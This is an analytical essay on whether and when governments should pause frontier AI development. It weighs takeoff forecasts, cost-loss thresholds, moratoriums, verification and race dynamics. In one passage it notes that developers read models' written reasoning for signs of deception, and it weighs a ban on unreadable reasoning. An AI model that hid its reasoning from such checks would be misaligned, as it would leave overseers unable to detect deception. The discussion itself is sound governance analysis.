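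The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so the short-term scores give no reason to prefer the low estimates of extinction or the high ones. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended current trends. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Neither formula would predict a takeoff, which by definition breaks the trend, so their success is not evidence against one.

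Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work elsewhere keep underestimating it, though he reports that some experts don't see a problem. He also describes a difficulty that affects e. The answer to a question such as "if governments pause, what is the chance of catastrophe?" depends on the circumstances in which they would pause as well as on the effect of pausing.

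The distortion can be large, as in a hypothetical case where warning signs have an even chance of appearing. If they appear, the chance of catastrophe is 40% without a pause and 20% with one. If they don't, it is 4% without a pause and 2% with one. Governments pause 90% of the time if they see warning signs and 10% of the time if they don't. The chance of catastrophe is then about 18% when governments pause and 8% when they don't, and a perfectly accurate forecaster would report those two numbers. Pausing halves the danger whether or not warning signs appear, but a careless reader of the forecast would conclude that it more than doubles the danger. Alexander's sources suggest adding other relevant circumstances to the question as conditions, which AI forecasters could do easily, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

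### Percentages and "1 in X"

The wording of a question can affect probability estimates far more than the method of pooling them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* points out that in the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, switching from percentages to "1 in X" cut the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold change. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Before answering in the "1 in X" format, respondents saw ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

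The value of a pause differs greatly between the two wordings. If a pause could halve the total risk of extinction from AI, and each life is valued at $10 million, the pause would be worth up to $100,000 per person at a 2% risk, but 17 cents at a risk of 1 in 30 million.

The way each question was asked influences the answer. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% and mean something much smaller. The list of examples pushes estimates down because it made rare events the standard of comparison. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects.

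An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts had already formed opinions on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still shift an estimate by a factor of 750. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance. Dividing that by 750 gives about 1 in 200,000, and a pause that halved the risk would then be worth about $25 a person instead of $19,000.

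Most of the takeoff credences in the table above are high enough that this effect is unlikely to distort them much. It is more likely to distort q for people who think a takeoff is harmless. Their 1% or 5% may be the smallest number they thought of writing down, and the left-hand column of the grid is based on answers like these. If their true q is a thousand times lower, the threshold is a thousand times higher, and no forecast of takeoff could justify a pause.

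### When the range straddles the threshold

In the middle cell of the grid, the threshold is 20%, and forecasts for the next year range from Erdil's 3% to Christiano's 33%. A government that gives these two forecasts equal weight arrives at a probability of 18%, so continuing is slightly better. If it gives Christiano's forecast more than 57% of the weight, the probability passes 20% and it should pause.

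If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 units and the cost of the pause is 1, continuing is better than pausing by only 0.1 units at a credence of 18%. Either mistake would lose much more. If 3% is right, a needless pause wastes 0.85 units on average, and if 33% is right, failing to pause loses 0.65. Finding out which forecast is right before choosing would be worth about a third of the cost of the pause, provided that the answer came before takeoff. If everyone agreed on 18%, the average would be the same but there would be no dispute to resolve, so a pooled number also hides the value of resolving the disagreement.

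Uncertainty about the columns calls for the same treatment, but the values to average are those of q·e, not the thresholds. For someone who has no idea which of the three values of q·e is right, the average is 0.137, which gives a threshold of about 7% in the middle row. Averaging that row's thresholds of 100%, 20% and 2.9% would wrongly give 41%. The correct figure is lower because the chance that a pause would do a great deal of good counts for more than the chance that it would do almost none. Adding a fourth, equally likely case, in which the pause raises the chance of catastrophe by ten points, increases the threshold to 13%. Christiano's forecast exceeds both 7% and 13%. Erdil's, at 3–10%, exceeds 7% only near the top of its range and is always below 13%.

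Some officials would rather plan for the worst by using the highest credible probability of takeoff instead of an average. That accounts for the danger of takeoff but not the danger of pausing. Applying the same rule to the pause means assuming the lowest credible e, which may be negative if rivals overtake or stored computing power makes the eventual takeoff faster. If e is negative, no probability of takeoff would justify a pause. Worst-case reasoning can therefore support either choice, and the only way to compare the two dangers is to put a probability on each.

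## What a probability above the threshold justifies

Suppose a government has settled on a probability of takeoff, and it is higher than the threshold for a pause. That doesn't yet show that the government should pause now. The argument needs several more premises:

1. The probability of takeoff, p, is above the threshold, p\*.
2. Pausing is better than every other option, and not only better than doing nothing.
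3. Pausing now is better than pausing later.
4. The government can bring about the kind of pause whose cost and effect it used to calculate p\*.
5. C and L are the costs and losses that the government ought to count.
6. Minimising expected cost is the right way to choose, even if the loss is enormous and its probability small.

Therefore, the government should pause now.

Forecasts are evidence mainly about p. The other premises need separate arguments, and someone who rejects any of them can accept a high forecast and still oppose a pause today.

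### Cheaper measures

In the first worked example, a pause costs 1% of the loss and cuts the chance that a takeoff ends in catastrophe from 20% to 15%, so the threshold is 20%. A measure that cut the chance by the same amount at a hundredth of the cost would have a threshold of 0.2%. Cheaper measures are usually less effective than a pause, but even if this one were only a tenth as effective, its threshold would be 2%. The lowest near-term forecast, derived from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reaches 2%.

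If a cheaper measure exists, the government should compare the pause with that measure. The pause then has to justify its extra cost by the extra danger it removes, so it is better only when

p > (C − C′)/[q·(e − e′)·L],

where C′ and e′ are the cost and effect of the cheaper measure. If that measure removes half as much danger as the pause for a hundredth of the cost, the threshold is 0.99/2.5, or about 40%. Christiano's forecast of one in three is above 20% but not above 40%.

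This formula treats the pause and the cheaper measure as alternatives, but the government could do both. If the pause still removed a quarter of the danger the cheaper measure left, the threshold for the pause would be only 23%. Cheap measures therefore weaken the case for a pause mainly when they remove the same part of the danger that the pause would.

A probability above the threshold might justify a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read. Most current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and developers can check it for signs of deception. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, interviewed Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Ord guessed that companies might give up readable reasoning to halve the computing power they need, a saving they already find every couple of months by other means. If he is right, the ban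 would set them back very little. Wiblin knew of no company that had gone far towards unreadable reasoning, so none would lose much by agreeing to the ban. Ord warned that it could be hard to check whether everyone was complying.

#### Building the means to pause

Other measures that impose little burden do not reduce the danger themselves but make a later pause possible. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for measures like these, not for a pause.

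If a government gives equal weight to forecasts of 3% and 33%, finding out which is right is worth about a third of the cost of a pause, but only if the government can pause when the answer is 33%. If a measure that made a pause possible cost a hundredth as much as the pause itself, it would be worth about three times its cost even if the answer arrived in time in only one case out of ten.

Research on verification could be especially valuable. In Gan's model of a pause agreement between two countries, each must be able to catch the other secretly resuming development in time to respond. Stockpiled computing power makes cheating quicker, so the countries need more monitoring, until it costs one of them more than the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much,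 the countries would have no reason to sign. The exact months are only illustrative because Gan assumed what each country would gain from the agreement.

Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union needed to prove to each other that they had scrapped nuclear bombers, and someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He says many people who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day thinking about it. If good ideas take years to find, a government should fund the search long before it is ready to pause.

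The risk is that preparation replaces a pause. Companies and politicians could keep funding verification research indefinitely and point to it whenever anyone proposed stopping. A government could guard against this by announcing in advance what probability of takeoff would lead it to use the resulting tools.

### Pausing now or later

A pause now can be better than never pausing but worse than a pause next year. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wiblin did not sign it and now thinks the pause would have achieved almost nothing, because the models were too weak to be dangerous or to help with safety research. By the same reasoning, the case for a pause may be stronger in 2027 than in 2023, and stronger still in 2028.

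Whether to wait depends on how much of the danger would come during the wait. Suppose a pause now would remove a quarter of the danger from takeoffs over the next three years, while a pause in a year would remove half of the danger still to come. Waiting is better if less than half of the three-year danger falls in the first year.

Someone who spreads the danger evenly over the three years should wait a year, because pausing then removes half of the remaining two-thirds, or a third of the total, while pausing now removes a quarter. Someone who gives takeoff a one-in-three chance within a year and a 50% chance within three puts two-thirds of the danger in the first year. Pausing after a year would then remove only a sixth of the total, so this person should pause now. Two people can therefore agree that p is above the threshold and disagree about when to act.

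Ord accepts that the case might be stronger in 2028, but adds that 2028 might be too late. He points out that governments may take a year to act on a call for a pause, so people who want one next year may have to ask for it now. That is a good reason to start the political work early, but not necessarily to stop development as soon as a government can.

The choice matters less if a government can pause more than once. Wiblin fears that it can't, because a premature halt would look like a false alarm and make the next one harder to impose. Ord thinks the opposite is more likely, because people would get used to the restriction, investors who had bet on unlimited progress would write off their losses, and fewer new investors would replace them. Neither has direct evidence, since no country has tried pausing.

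When Wiblin asked how governments should handle such uncertainty, Ord compared AI to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others not for ten. The town needs both an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later, rather than simply choosing the forecast it prefers.

### Pauses and moratoriums

A threshold calculated for one kind of halt doesn't apply to another. Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which lasts until people decide to lift it. He prefers a moratorium because he thinks the word "pause" implies that society wants superintelligence, but not quite yet. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he compares a moratorium to deciding not to go skydiving, a decision that stands but could change if your child showed you good evidence that it was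 safe.

The cost of a one-year pause is fairly predictable, but the cost of a moratorium depends on when people lift it. If the chance of lifting it is one in four each year, it will last four years on average and cost four times as much as a one-year pause. It may also remove more danger. If q is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the moratorium would avert 16 units of loss in a takeoff and cost 4, so the threshold would be 25%, not much above the 20% for the one-year pause. If e were only 0.5, the threshold would be 40%.

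These figures leave out the benefits that a takeoff might bring. Suppose, as in Bostrom's analysis, that one in 40 people now alive dies each year and that a good takeoff would prevent those deaths. Four years of delay would then cause about 9 more units of loss if a takeoff was coming, and the 25% threshold would rise to about 60%. The case for a moratorium can therefore be weak even when the case for a one-year pause is strong, at least for someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

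Ord doesn't know exactly what a moratorium should forbid. The options he describes include a ceiling on capability, a limit on its yearly growth, and a cap on the computing power companies use for automated AI research. He has generally favoured limits on computing power because legislators can write them into law and inspectors can check them. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI would be much harder to enforce, although a panel of judges could rule on borderline cases. A government needs to choose a rule before it can estimate C and e.

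Wiblin worries that several companies would reach the ceiling and wait there, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended, with far more chips than before. Ord suggests that governments could also restrict the supply of chipmaking equipment, which may only require stopping one company, ASML, from supplying its most advanced machines. That would slow the stockpiling but make the moratorium more expensive.

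A government's order to halt AI development may not produce a real pause. Suppose the order has an even chance of producing one with an e of 0.25, and that otherwise companies abroad carry on and the danger rises by a tenth. The average e is then 0.075, which raises the threshold from 20% to 67%. An international moratorium might avoid this, but it would have to last. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. That is nearly twice as long as Gan's agreement could hold, even if monitoring cost half as much.

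### Whose costs and losses count

A company, a country and humanity as a whole can have very different thresholds for the same pause. Suppose a one-year pause would cost an AI company a fifth of its value, and a catastrophe would cost it everything. If the company considers only its own value, C/L is 20%. With a q·e of 0.05 the threshold is 400%, so the company would refuse to pause even if it were certain that a takeoff was coming. This calculation leaves out the deaths themselves and counts only the loss of customers and staff.

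The gap is smaller for a country. If a country with 4% of the world's people pays the entire cost of a pause and counts only its own citizens' lives, its C/L is 25 times the world's. But if the only cost is lost output equal to 1% of a year's consumption for everyone on Earth, at American income levels, the world's C/L is only 0.004%. The country's is then 0.1%, and its threshold is 2%. Even a selfish government therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction, which would kill its own citizens too.

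Military and economic leadership is harder to account for. Roussel and colleagues weigh the harm of a catastrophe against what a state would gain by winning the race, so a government that prizes supremacy would pause only to avoid a worse catastrophe. For the world as a whole, much of that gain cancels out because one country gains power at its rival's expense. It does not cancel out if an authoritarian state's victory would leave everyone worse off, as Amodei believes. An official who includes the loss of a national lead in C should say which of these views the figure represents.

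C and L should cover the same people, whether that is one person or everyone. Counting every human life in L but only one country's lost output in C gives a threshold that is too low both for that country and for the world.

### Small probabilities of enormous losses

If L includes all the future generations that extinction would prevent, a 0.002% chance of takeoff can justify a pause. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning, and philosophers have studied why.

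In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and doubles with each extra toss. A player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4 and so on, so each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the average prize. There is no limit to the number of tosses, so the average is infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, but would win more than $100 only one time in 64.

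Pascal's Mugging has the same structure. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close to death. He proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, Monton leaves the cutoff to each person, within reason. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in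 144,768.

#### The case for counting tiny probabilities

Philosophers call the opposing view fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that a certain, modest benefit is always worse than a tiny chance of a large enough one, however tiny the chance. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also gives the version for disasters, which is the one that matters for a pause. It holds that any certain harm is less bad than a tiny chance of some extreme enough disaster.

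One of Wilkinson's arguments starts from a swap most people would make, giving up a guaranteed benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a million times greater. It seems reasonable to keep making such swaps, each time accepting a slightly lower chance of something vastly better. After about 13,800 swaps, the chance is one in a million. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to refuse one of these swaps, although it looks just like the one before.

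A strict cutoff also makes tiny differences in probability matter far too much. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a pause with a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction might be worth trillions of dollars, while one with a 0.99 in 10,000 chance would be worth nothing. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

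Another way to avoid fanaticism is to let extra value count for less and less as the total grows, up to a ceiling. Wilkinson objects that a choice made today could then depend on events it cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because their lives are part of the total.

Wilkinson also doubts that intuition is a good guide here. In the studies he cites, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and many thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes matter for AI because many people give an AI catastrophe a probability of about this size, and the mistakes lead people to do too little. But they don't show that intuitions about a one-in-a-billion chance are wrong.

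#### Why the dispute matters less at 20%

The probability to compare with a cutoff is p·q·e, the chance that the pause prevents a catastrophe. If p is 20% and q·e is 0.05, it is 1%, or 100 times Buffon's cutoff and about 1,400 times Condorcet's. If p is 2% and q·e is 0.01, it is 2 in 10,000, still twice Buffon's. Someone who accepts any of these figures can agree with Monton and still favour a pause. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes the same point about efforts to reduce risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

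Even when takeoff is likely, the chance that a pause prevents a catastrophe can still be below a cutoff, because q or e may be tiny. If p is 20%, q is 1 in 1,000 and a pause removes a tenth of the danger, that chance is 1 in 50,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff but above Condorcet's. Among people who answered in the "1 in X" format, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, far below both cutoffs. For people who believe such a figure, the argument for a pause does depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss.

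The cutoffs are more of a problem for individuals and single companies, since one small contribution may have almost no chance of being decisive. Kosonen compares this to defending Earth from an asteroid. If each of many defences is very unlikely to work, someone who ignores small chances would launch none of them, even if launching them all would almost certainly save the Earth. She thinks people should consider what the whole group could achieve. A commenter replied that this is hard to justify for someone who judges each action only by its own consequences. A government deciding for all its companies doesn't have this problem, because it controls the whole group.

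Counting only people alive today avoids the dispute altogether. L is then large but not astronomical, and on the lost-output estimate the thresholds are still well below 1%.

### Imposing risks on strangers

Some people reject the cost–loss rule for a different reason. Suppose a company thinks a takeoff is 20% likely and would have a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 1%. Under the rule, the company should continue if a pause would cost 1% of the loss from a catastrophe and remove only a fifth of that risk. Ord points out that a 1% chance of killing everyone means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and that most of the people at risk have had no say.

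Ord thinks developers should have to meet the normal standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers, an idea he credits to Bengio. He also thinks it would be wrong to create superintelligence against the will of most people, many of whom have never thought about it. He would want at least half of the world's people to consider it a good idea. On this view, it is not enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms, because the people who bear the risk have not accepted it. Ord's case doesn't depend on expecting an imminent takeoff. He thinks an intelligence explosion probably won't happen, and his median date for transformative AI is 2038.

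Ord's version of the rule against imposing risk without consent requires only the standards that society already applies elsewhere. Nobody could live by a rule against imposing any risk without consent, since drivers and airlines endanger strangers every day. But the existing standards are strict. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1% a month is about 14,000 times the risk that American aviation rules allow.

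A better objection is that a moratorium also imposes harm without consent. If a good takeoff would cure diseases, some people will die waiting, and most of them will have had no vote on the delay. One reply, which many moral traditions support, is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. But people who judge policies only by their results would count both sets of deaths equally, so they would return to the cost–loss rule.

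The consent view also doesn't settle what a company should do if a rival intends to go ahead anyway. A company that stops no longer imposes the risk itself, but the strangers may be in just as much danger.

### What inaction shows

The rule also implies that someone who accepts the values of p, q, e and L but doesn't pause is acting as if the cost of pausing, C, were greater than p·q·e·L. With p at 20% and q·e at 0.05, the pause would have to cost more than 1% of the loss. On Jones's figures, 1% of the loss is $100,000 for each American, or two and a half years of consumption. With p at 50% and q·e at 0.35, the pause would have to cost more than 17.5% of the loss.

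A government that accepted the first set of numbers but did not pause would therefore have to explain why a one-year pause would be so expensive. Lost output alone could hardly make it that expensive. The government might reply that it rejects one of the numbers, prefers a cheaper measure, or is waiting for a better moment. A democratic government might also want to pause but lack the votes.

The inference is much weaker for a company that fears its rivals will not stop. The q·e of 0.05 applies to a pause that everyone observes. If one company stopped alone, it might remove only 2% of the danger instead of 25%. With q still at 0.2, its refusal to pause would show only that it puts the cost of pausing above 0.08% of the loss. If its pause would remove no danger, any cost would be reason enough to continue, so continuing would be no evidence of how much it fears a catastrophe.

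The race model by Roussel and colleagues shows the same problem for countries. The table gives one state's average payoff for each combination of choices when two evenly matched states each consider a catastrophe five times as bad as victory is good. The payoffs are calculated from the paper's formulas, with a safe victory worth 1 and a safe defeat worth 0.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
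| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| This state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Both states do best if both pause. But if either expects the other to race, racing is slightly better than pausing alone, so both may race and end up much worse off. Their racing doesn't show that neither fears losing control, because it is consistent with a catastrophe up to about nine times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation a problem of trust. Gan's model also has two stable outcomes, an agreement with monitoring and a race, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects of the other.

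Public support for a joint pause is not reliable evidence either, because a company can endorse an agreement it expects never to happen without giving anything up. Its response to measures that sacrifice little and don't depend on its rivals is more informative. For example, letting outside evaluators watch its automated research would take away little of a company's lead. If the company accepts that a takeoff is 20% likely and that this measure would cut the chance of catastrophe in a takeoff by half a percentage point, refusing implies that it considers the measure's drawbacks greater than 0.1% of the loss from a catastrophe. Fear of being overtaken would explain much less of that refusal than of a refusal to pause.
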